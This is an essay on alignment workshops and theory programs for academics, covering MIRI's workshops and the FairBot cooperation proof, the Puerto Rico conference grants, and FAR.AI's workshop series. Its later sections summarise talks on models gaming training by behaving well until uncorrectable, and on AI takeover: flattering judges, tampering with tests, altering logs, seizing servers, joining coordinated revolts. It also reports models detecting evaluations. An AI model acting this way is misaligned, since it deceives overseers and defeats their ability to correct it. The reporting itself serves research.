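# Workshops and Theory-Institute Programs That Bring Academics into AI Alignment

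## What these meetings are for and how to judge them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Since the early 2010s, alignment researchers have organised meetings to interest established academics in their questions. Some are two-day workshops for machine learning professors. Others are summits for mathematicians, or long programs at research centres such as the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The organisers hope that some visitors will go home and work on alignment, alone or with people they met. Some have, but it is hard to find out whether they did so because of the meeting. Without knowing that, we can't judge which kinds of meeting are worth holding.

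### The problem and the people it might need

Misalignment can occur without advanced AI. In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes a familiar case in which a company wants its content recommender to benefit users. Nobody defines "benefit", so the engineers measure the time people spend on the platform and train the system to increase it. Material that leaves a user angry or misinformed then scores well as long as it holds attention. The training worked, but the engineers had already made the mistake of substituting a convenient measurement for the goal.

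Levine divides building an AI system into five stages (define, measure, train, test, deploy) and uses an imagined tool for proving inequalities to show how each of the first four can go wrong. The tool may correctly prove a weaker statement than the mathematician meant. It may score well because the benchmark is full of short template problems. It may fail on zero denominators because they were rare in its training examples, and still pass its tests because the test problems reuse the forms of the training problems. Machine learning researchers mostly work on training and testing, and Levine wants people from other fields to work on defining and measuring.

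The same gaps become more serious when people can no longer check the work. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes superintelligence without magic, as a system that works faster than people, has better rules of thumb in many domains, and is even harder to interpret than today's models, while human intelligence stays roughly where it is. Scott Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, also based on a 2025 talk, puts the worry in terms of testing. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said during tests that it wants to be helpful and harmless. It may go on acting that way after release, or it may have said so because it recognised the test. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training, and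 Aaronson points out that existing theorems help very little with that.

Aaronson's field is theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can compute, prove or keep secret, and what resources they need to do it. He describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things and seeing what works. The fear is that methods with no theoretical support will fail on a system much cleverer than the ones researchers tested them on. A theorem would be a different kind of assurance, if anyone could find the right one to prove. This is the main reason to involve theorists, and Irving argues more broadly that a young field should try ideas from many disciplines. Another reason is that AI companies recruit heavily from universities, as the mathematician Xiaoyu He observes in a quote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), so academics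 bring their views on safety to those companies.

A visiting theorist may still find nothing to work on. After several years in alignment, Aaronson reports that he has no systematic answer to what theory can contribute, only a collection of problems where it has helped or plausibly could. The well-known results about how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover all assume a precise mathematical statement to check. Nobody has such a statement for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and Aaronson suspects that writing one down is most of the problem. Organisers who invite mathematicians to an alignment meeting are therefore making the unusual request that they help find the questions.

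### Complaints on both sides

ILIAD is a conference on the mathematical and conceptual side of alignment. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, which also suggests a plan for an alignment journal, lists complaints the conference's organisers have heard. Some academics find alignment work sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to reinventing it, while some alignment researchers find academia slow, incremental and unwilling to confront the hard problems. The organisers see a good deal of truth in both sets of complaints.

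Vagueness is the academic complaint with the best support, because insiders make it too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that writers on alignment often leave the word "values" undefined. Irving concedes that the field's core concepts are fuzzy. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum thread from the summer of 2026, one commenter calls many of the field's mathematical problems either ill-defined or intractable, and a working mathematician agrees. The commenter's example is the counterlogical, a question about what would follow if some false statement of mathematics were true. Before anyone can prove a theorem about counterlogicals, someone has to decide what properties a good answer should have. That is a philosophical task, so a mathematician who came to prove theorems may reasonably feel misled.

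The charge of carelessness is harder to assess. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives fairly specific testimony that specialists in language processing are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, who rediscover methods the specialists already had. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. But one person did all the coding, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28% within the statistical margin, and nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously. Because the pilot included only alignment papers, it also can't show that alignment researchers check their work less than researchers elsewhere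 in machine learning do.

Social distance makes all this worse. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view the field with suspicion, as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A meeting meant to win people over has to contend with that suspicion.

Alignment researchers' most common complaint about academia is that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. *The role of academia in AI safety* traces the attitude to an early community that built its own research centres because it thought universities were not ready. Yet when David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they did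 not publish in machine learning venues, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were busy. Academia is hardly to blame for any of these reasons, and a well-run meeting could at least introduce these researchers to more people.

An alignment researcher in the *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thread is more pessimistic, doubting that anyone can feasibly point newcomers at the parts of the problem that matter, because few people will spend years on a question that has no clear form. If that is right, these meetings are mostly a waste of time. Another participant asks whether the opposite strategy, turning pieces of alignment into "nice little math problem[s]" that a mathematician could not resist, ever brought in anyone who would otherwise have lost interest.

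### What each format asks of a visitor

The easiest invitation to accept is to a bridging workshop, a meeting of a few days that brings together researchers from other fields and alignment researchers. *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023) describes an early example of the current kind, held over two days in February 2023 with 80 prominent machine learning researchers as guests. Organisers can make attending easier still by choosing a place where the guests will be anyway. The *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, for example, took place just before a major machine learning conference. Visitors hear short talks and have many conversations, with no homework or commitment to return. Lim, in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, recalls ten-minute talks that gave a quick survey of the field, and so many one-to-one meetings that her description of her own project improved each time she gave it. Two days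 is enough time to learn which problems exist and who works on them, but not to learn an unfamiliar theory. Some workshops are also too large for everyone to meet, as was the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, with more than 200 researchers, policymakers and others.

A summit of one or two weeks is much harder for a visitor to attend, since few professors can leave during term. But the lectures can build on one another, so a speaker on Thursday can assume the mathematics taught on Monday. This suits a subject that requires a lot of technical background. Two people can also use the evenings to start on a problem and find out whether they like working together.

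A theory institute hosts visiting scholars for weeks or months to work on a theme, and runs workshops during their stay. Visitors arrange leave from teaching and often move to another city. They have time to fail at one problem and start another, with the same colleagues nearby. But the theme may be much broader than alignment, and a visitor can then spend a productive semester there while barely working on alignment.

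Participants in an unconference propose and lead the sessions themselves, so they need initiative more than time. This favours people who already know what they want to discuss. A newcomer can still lead a session on their own field, which may be the most useful thing they can offer. An unconference is also easy to combine with other formats. In Vienna, nearly 100 people stayed for an informal one the day after the workshop.

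Finally, an organiser can attach a conference to a grant fund, as the AI Security Institute did in October 2025 with the safety organisation FAR.AI and a fund called the Alignment Project. Attendees who want the money have to write a proposal, which makes them turn a vague interest into a plan. But a grant also pays for research time, regardless of the quality of the talks. If grantees later produce papers, it will be hard to separate the effect of the conference from that of the funding.

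### A ladder of outcomes

What a visitor does afterwards can range from nothing to a new career. It helps to set the possibilities in order of commitment:

1. The person attended.
2. The person came back to another alignment meeting.
3. The person wrote a paper on alignment or took a grant for it.
4. The person changed research agenda, so that alignment became a continuing part of their work.
5. The person changed job for alignment, or founded an organisation.

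Attendance is one-off if the attendee has no later alignment work that anyone can find, even if they come back for more talks. A lasting collaboration is either joint work between people a meeting brought together or a newcomer's own alignment work, and it must still be visible a year or more later. A single paper written in the month after a summit doesn't qualify unless more work follows it.

Aaronson's career shows the upper part of the ladder. By his account, OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, so a job offer brought him into alignment, as organisers hope workshops will do for other academics. He spent a two-year leave at OpenAI, where he designed a method for marking a language model's text so that a detector with the right key can recognise it. He then won a three-year grant to build a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin.

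A more dramatic case is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won the Fields Medal in 2026. In July, Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that Tsimerman would join OpenAI to work on safety. In September, Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that he was co-founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The announcement of such a move would read much the same whether a workshop, a book, a colleague or the news had prompted it.

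The ladder measures commitment, not benefit. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* complains that leading mathematicians are joining OpenAI without having thought about catastrophic risk for five minutes. A job change counts here only if the new work is on alignment, and even then the work may be poor.

### Why the record is hard to read

People who accept an invitation to an alignment meeting are already curious about alignment, and organisers invite them partly for that reason. Their later work would look better than the average professor's even if the meeting had no effect on them. This selection also distorts comparisons between formats. Someone who rearranges a semester to attend a program was probably already closer to working on alignment than someone who came to a conference two days early for a workshop. Longer programs will therefore tend to show better results per visitor whether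 or not they do more good.

Most of the available accounts come from organisers, who naturally report what went well. FAR.AI's *Past Events* page quotes Anca Dragan, whom it lists as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, calling the Alignment Workshop her "go-to event in alignment". Her endorsement is good evidence that specialists find the workshop useful, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the workshop turns outsiders into specialists. To judge that, we would need the names of people who came once and never returned, which organisers have little reason to publish.

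The biggest difficulty in judging these meetings is that nobody observes what the attendees would have done without them. Suppose 100 academics attend a workshop and 10 later publish on alignment, but 7 of those 10 would have done so anyway. The organisers can truthfully report 10 new alignment authors, although the workshop produced only 3. If it cost $210,000, that is $21,000 per author by the organisers' count and $70,000 by the correct one. If only 2 of the 10 would have published anyway, the workshop would have produced 8, but the public record would be the same.

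A comparison group would help, but the estimate would still be very uncertain. To continue the invented example, suppose the organisers also follow 100 similar academics who did not attend, and 7 of them publish. The estimated effect is again three extra authors, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about five fewer to about eleven more. One workshop therefore can't show whether attending makes a difference, even with a good control group, and real workshops have rarely had one.

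The number who would have come to alignment anyway has also changed over time. In 2013 it was eccentric for a professor to take up the subject. By late 2025 Saphra was calling safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. An organiser in 2025 could therefore expect more guests to take up alignment afterwards than an organiser in 2013 could, even if the meeting was no better.

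A search of attendees' publications can also miss a meeting's effects. For example, a professor who never writes on alignment may send three students into the field. A paper by two people who had never worked together before, on a problem that one of them presented at the meeting, is better evidence because it is hard to explain without the meeting. An acknowledgement that names the event and a newcomer's dated account of what changed their mind are also useful. Organisers most readily publish headcounts, which are the weakest evidence.

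## The first workshops for mathematicians and AI professors, 2012 to 2017

Two organisations made early attempts to interest academics in alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gathered small groups of mathematicians and programmers to prove theorems together, and counted on the problems themselves to interest them. The Future of Life Institute relied more on respectability and money. It gathered well-known AI professors and company founders, published an open letter, and then offered grants.

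### MIRI's bet on mathematics

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, spent years mainly on public outreach before it turned to technical research in early 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, a colleague of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, says one reason was that technical work got much more traction with academics than strategy work did. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the workshops were meant to find people to hire, show the problems to more researchers, and make progress on them.

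The first workshop, in November 2012, was a week-long experiment in which four people worked on how an AI could prove, before replacing itself with a better version, that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. So if both versions reason from the same axioms, the old one can't prove that the new one is trustworthy. The participants found a way around a related theorem, Alfred Tarski's result that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, by using probabilities instead of truth and falsehood. They proved that a solution exists without showing how to construct it.

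MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. The April one lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, but only five could stay the whole time. The other workshops lasted a week and had 8 to 13 participants. Each began with a day or two of tutorials, and then everyone worked on the problems.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

The best-known result from the April workshop concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2.

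Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a version of the game in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A pair of these is a program equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to end the cooperation. A program could try simulating its opponent instead, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

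FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in a standard system of axioms called Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation seems consistent with these rules, but so does mutual defection, with each program defecting because it found no proof. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic:

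> If the system proves □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), then the system proves P.

The system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is strange, because the statement sounds like something we should accept for every P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

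1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts by examining the programs.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who has a proof of the combined statement "A and B" also has a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 3 and 2 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
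5. This is exactly what Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. So Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. A proof of B therefore exists, and the first FairBot finds it and cooperates. The second finds a proof of A and does the same.

The two programs cooperate because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would make both defect. The proof also works for programs that look different, including ones that are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms.

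FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect and earn more. A second program, PrudentBot, fixes this flaw by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for this second proof, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot would defect against the constant defector requires showing that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out false proofs of its own.

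Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether this means intelligent machines will cooperate in practice, because their players exchange source code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations.

### What the workshop contributed

Barasz and colleagues write that they developed the project at MIRI's April 2013 workshop. Such acknowledgements are usually good evidence that a meeting mattered, but MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) shows that much of the work came earlier. That history is based on conversations with many of the contributors.

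Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, had already proved that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished draft that the paper credits. Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Wisconsin, had been working on a related program since early 2012 and had started a draft of the paper that September. At the workshop he gave the others a tutorial on his program. Trying to modify it led them to a general class of programs that includes FairBot, and two Google engineers, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote software to check how any two members of the class would play. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, invented PrudentBot. Later workshops helped correct the draft. In September the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one claim was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected, and LaVictoire took the proof out.

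Three weeks together turned one person's draft into a better paper with six authors. They were Yudkowsky, two engineers, two graduate students and a postdoc, and four of the six had already worked together at the 2012 workshop. The case suggests that workshops can help interested people finish something, but it is little evidence of whether workshops can interest a professor who has never thought about alignment.

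Researchers have at least continued to build on the work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a 2019 journal article by Andrew Critch, who was at the April workshop, that extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. It also cites a 2022 paper on the same kind of game by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. Dennis attended a MIRI workshop in 2017, but he was already at Berkeley, where Russell teaches, and may have learned about the subject there. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the FairBot proof.

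### Hires and one-time visitors

The workshops worked well for recruiting staff. At least ten attendees later joined MIRI, according to the participant lists in its *Research Workshops* and its hiring announcements.

| Attendee | First workshop listed, and affiliation then | Joined MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Marcello Herreshoff | November 2012, Google | 2017 |
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2013, Bristol | 2014 |
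| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013, Wisconsin | by 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013, Berkeley | by 2016 |
| Jessica Taylor | April 2013, Stanford | by 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013, University of Southern California | by 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013, Google | 2014 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015, Twitter | 2017 |
| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015, UCLA | by 2016 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | August 2016, Berkeley | by 2017 |

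Soares is the most striking case. He worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses in time for the December 2013 workshop (MIRI, 2014), and by his own account in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, the job offer came soon afterwards. He was running the institute by mid-2015. Herreshoff, by contrast, had worked with Yudkowsky on these problems for years before the first workshop. Some attendees took up alignment elsewhere. Jan Leike, who came in 2013 and 2015 as a student, later went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he studied how AI systems can learn when oversight is missing.

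The workshops have a much weaker record with established academics. Of the 35 participants in 2013, only 3 held a faculty post and almost all were under 30. The mathematician John Baez, who wrote two blog posts about the December workshop, appears once on MIRI's lists, as do Easwaran and the causal inference researcher Ilya Shpitser. They may have done related work later, but there is no sign that the workshops changed their research agendas.

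MIRI conceded in a review that showing people the problems had led to less independent work than it had hoped. The researchers it most wanted to attract complained that its work was not formal enough, or took too much effort to understand. MIRI could make a problem more attractive by removing the references to AI, but it had noticed that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics tended to drift towards versions that were no use for alignment. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to recruit academics with a neat puzzle, even FairBot, which is one of the neatest in the field.

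### The 2016 colloquium and the end of the workshops

In 2015 MIRI switched to three-day introductory workshops and held six of them between May and August, with around ten people at each. The following summer it ran a larger program with the Future of Humanity Institute, the 22-day Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which had 17 talks and four weekend workshops. More than 50 people from 25 institutions took part, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, but on an average day about 15 were present.

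The colloquium also differed from the earlier workshops in that professors such as Russell, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State and Francesca Rossi of Padua came to present their own research, instead of being asked to adopt MIRI's agenda. Participants began some collaborations, and several participants built simple test environments to study questions such as whether a learning system lets people interrupt it. But attendees said they would have liked more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

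Nine workshops followed over the next two years, five of them before the end of 2016, and each lasted two or three days. The last workshops for newcomers were in March and April 2017. A gathering that November was for researchers who already knew the field, and the final one on MIRI's list, in July 2018, was mostly for interns.

MIRI does not seem to have explained why the series ended, but its priorities had clearly changed. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes new research directions that involved building software and required skills that were much easier to hire for. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers, and one participant joined the staff and four became interns. That November it also stopped publishing most of its results because it feared that open publication could speed up progress towards an uncontrolled superintelligence, according to Axios'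 *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The secrecy came too late to have ended the workshops by itself, but it would have made them hard to revive, because outsiders can't do much with a problem if the latest work on it is secret.

### Puerto Rico and the grants

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people in the caption of its group photograph, including Russell, Dietterich, the three founders of DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Speakers gave short talks on economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI, followed by panels, and the afternoons were free for discussion on the beach. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred attendees from sharing one another's statements without permission.

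An open letter followed within days. It argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to study how to make it robust and beneficial, and that they could begin at once. By 11 January it had more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). An accompanying document, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), gave examples of projects worth doing, which was useful to professors who agreed with the letter but didn't know what they could contribute.

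Musk then promised $10 million for research, and the institute invited proposals before the end of January. Nearly 300 applicants responded. In July the institute chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

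The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By then the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and probably would not have happened without the money. Another eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community, many of whom might have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

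Dewey had low confidence in his ratings, and he was an interested party because he had helped to run the competition and write the research priorities. Still, he and his colleagues at least asked what would have happened without the grants. MIRI did not ask the same question about its workshops when it reviewed them.

There seems to be no public record of how many of the 37 recipients are still in safety research. Russell, Dietterich and Rossi, who all won grants, spoke at MIRI's colloquium about a year later, and Russell was still publishing on cooperation between programs in 2022. But Russell and Christiano were already interested before they won grants. Russell had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Christiano had attended MIRI's first workshop in 2012. The money is more likely to have changed Dietterich's research. His project was about how a learning system can recognise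 situations its designers never anticipated, but we can't tell how much of it he would have done anyway.

### Did the letter and the money do more than the talks?

The talks in Puerto Rico seem to have mattered less than the letter and the grants. In a press release, Kumar credited the letter's wide support with persuading Musk to donate. The letter also reached people who had not attended the conference. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The papers and projects that anyone has counted came from the grants.

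However, the conference had effects beyond the talks themselves. Musk attended and spoke, so his donation can't be credited to the letter alone. Staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, had paused their study of AI risk when they heard about the conference, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. They attended, and by March Open Philanthropy had made the subject a priority. The letter and the research priorities also drew on the discussions in San Juan. The organisers would probably have struggled to publish a letter with such prominent signatories so quickly if they had not just spent a weekend with many of them.

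Most plausibly, the money did more than the talks to produce new research, but the meeting helped to raise the money. The institute's next large conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, is consistent with this view but adds little support for it. Its main product was a list of 23 principles for AI, according to Longterm Wiki. Endorsing a principle doesn't commit anyone to a project, and the Asilomar conference is hard to connect to particular research, unlike the Puerto Rico meeting.

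Many of the grants were small. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and many of the winning projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, possibly because the sums were too small to justify the effort. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included so little deep learning, the technique behind almost every AI system that alignment researchers worry about today.

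## FAR.AI's alignment workshops, 2023 to 2026

Few of the Puerto Rico grants had gone to deep learning researchers. In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first in a series of workshops aimed at people in that field. It was held in San Francisco for 80 guests, whom Ngo describes as leading machine learning researchers. FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that also does safety research, hosted the second workshop that December and has continued the series since.

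### What the San Francisco audience heard

In *Opening Remarks*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted to expose mainstream machine learning researchers to ideas from alignment, and explained why so few had encountered them. Early alignment thinkers asked what would happen if machines could do science and engineering, without worrying about whether anyone could build them. Machine learning researchers had spent decades on computers so slow that recognising a handwritten digit was an achievement, and had learned to distrust big promises. Sutskever thought this pessimism was reasonable in the 1990s but no longer useful by the late 2010s.

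Sutskever then addressed the objection that engineers have always been able to make AI systems do what they want. He said this depends on how they train the system. A speech recogniser imitates transcripts that people wrote and understand, so its behaviour is unlikely to surprise anyone. A language model learns from a huge amount of internet text, and nobody knows exactly what it learns. His example was Sydney, the Bing chatbot personality that had recently embarrassed Microsoft. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, is even harder to control because it finds solutions that nobody thought of. Such solutions are welcome in a board game, but less so when the system acts in the world and people can't follow what it is doing.

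Jacob Steinhardt spoke about the problems of aligning very large models, and Dan Hendrycks surveyed research directions. Jan Leike discussed how to scale up reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Chris Olah spoke about interpretability. Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano gave the most speculative talks, and the audience interrupted both.

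### Cotra on why good test results can mislead

Several speakers had proposed measuring dangerous behaviour in the laboratory before it appears in the world. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, supported this but warned that the results would be hard to interpret. She used "situational awareness" to mean that a model understands that it is a model, how its developers train it, and what its human raters look for. She expected training to increase this understanding, because a model that has it can better predict what will earn a reward. Some of this understanding also helps users, since a chatbot that knows when its training ended can admit that it knows nothing about later events.

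Suppose a model has a lot of situational awareness and its only goal is to maximise its reward. As long as its developers can inspect and retrain it, being helpful is mostly the best way to get reward. Once it is running everywhere and nobody can correct it, the best way may be to seize the computers that record the reward. Cotra called this strategy "playing the training game". A model with some other goal would also have a reason to behave well at first, since developers who saw the goal would train it away.

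She illustrated the problem with three invented measurements. In the simplest, developers teach models not to flatter or manipulate users, and the number of examples needed falls from tens of thousands for a model with 10 billion parameters to a thousand for one with 100 billion and about three for one with 10 trillion. Large models may be naturally inclined to be safe, or they may just be quicker to work out what their trainers want to see.

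In Cotra's second example, a model writes code that ten levels of reviewer can check. At level 1, someone glances at the code for a minute, and at level 10 an expert studies it for as long as the company is willing to pay. Developers train the model not to hide bugs that low-level reviewers would catch, and then have better reviewers check its work. In her imagined results, training up to level 3 is enough to satisfy reviewers up to level 9, and the trend suggests that training up to level 4 would satisfy level 10. The model may have learned to be honest even where nobody can check, or it may have learned that level 10 is the best the company can do and be honest only up to that point. The company can't find out which by reviewing more code, because it has no reviewers above level 10.

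In the third measurement, researchers train a model not to manipulate people and then test whether it hides bugs in code. If larger models do better on the code test without being trained for it, they may have acquired a general goal of helping people, or they may have learned to predict which tests people are likely to run.

One listener suggested keeping the model from knowing whether it was in training. Cotra thought this was worth trying, but pointed out that a widely used model changes the world around it. To convince a model in 2025 that it was still 2023, developers would have to remove every clue that people were already using it everywhere. Another listener asked what was wrong with code if the best human reviewers could find no fault in it. Cotra agreed that there was no problem if developers gave the model only work they could check, but she feared that competition would tempt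 them to assign work they couldn't. When someone asked whether larger models need fewer examples, she said she wasn't sure, but that such a result would not necessarily be good news.

A sceptic could fairly object that this makes the danger very hard to disprove, since good behaviour fits both explanations. Cotra replied that researchers could look for other kinds of evidence, by examining what happens inside a model or by running the same tests on models whose situational awareness they had limited.

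### Christiano on how AI systems could take over

Christiano had invented PrudentBot at MIRI's workshop almost ten years earlier. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he imagined a world in which AI systems run factories and investment firms, write most code, and would fight any war. People can't keep up, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. If all of them wanted to disempower humanity, he argued, they would probably succeed. An audience member objected that this was nothing new, because a failure of the power grid could already kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano agreed that the ability to do harm was not the striking part of his claim. He had to explain why AI systems might want to take over, and why many would try at once.

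He traced the motive to how people would train these systems. People who don't understand the details of a system's work will tend to reward it when they like the results. The system could then earn rewards it doesn't deserve by flattering its judges, writing code that interferes with the tests, or altering logs to make a failure look like a success. It could also take over a server to stop anyone from investigating. In the most extreme case, AI systems acting together could disempower people altogether so that nobody could lower their rewards afterward.

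Someone asked why a system would keep trying more dangerous tricks. Christiano said it might not, because people would catch and punish many of the small ones. But the punishment could teach the system either not to cheat or to cheat only when it can make sure that nobody ever finds out. He didn't know which lesson it would learn from training.

Another person objected that developers need not build systems that simply chase a score. A system could instead remain uncertain about what people want and treat every reward as evidence about it. Christiano was interested in such methods, but said the problem could return if the system's initial beliefs or its rule for interpreting the evidence were wrong.

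To explain why many systems might rebel together, he compared them to people deciding whether to join a revolt. Many others will stop a lone rebel, so rebelling makes sense only if enough of them join. In an example with invented numbers, a system gains 1 from a successful takeover and loses 9 if it joins one that fails, so it should join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 90%. If a war weakens human control so much that the system would lose only 1 from a failed attempt, the threshold drops to 50%. If a few systems then start to misbehave, the others may decide it is time to join.

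Christiano would have been surprised by a warning as dramatic as an AI takeover of one country, such as North Korea, though he thought smaller failures were very likely. He worried that developers would respond to each failure by training against it, and so teach the systems to attempt only something big enough to succeed. He put the chance of the outcomes he described at tens of percent. He also predicted that if the danger was real, researchers would very probably demonstrate it in a laboratory first.

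This was a sensible way to address sceptical professors, because both speakers admitted what they didn't know and a listener who found Christiano's scenario far-fetched could still see a research problem in Cotra's. Researchers have since found some of the evidence the speakers hoped for. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that models look for grading scripts during tests and adjust their answers when they detect an evaluation. Awareness of being evaluated had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. At the next summer's workshop, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported that models change their behaviour more when they have reason to think someone is probably watching. These results support Cotra's claim that models would come to recognise tests, but they don't show that any model behaves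 well in order to take over later.

### The design of the series

| Workshop | Date | Size | Host conference | Audience, as FAR.AI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | None | Leading machine learning researchers |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS | Researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, with some officials |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML | Experts from academia, industry, government and nonprofits |
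| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None | Researchers and leaders from the same four sectors |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR | Researchers from academia, industry and government |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS | Researchers |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None | Researchers, policymakers and practitioners |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML | People from AI companies, academia, government and safety organisations |

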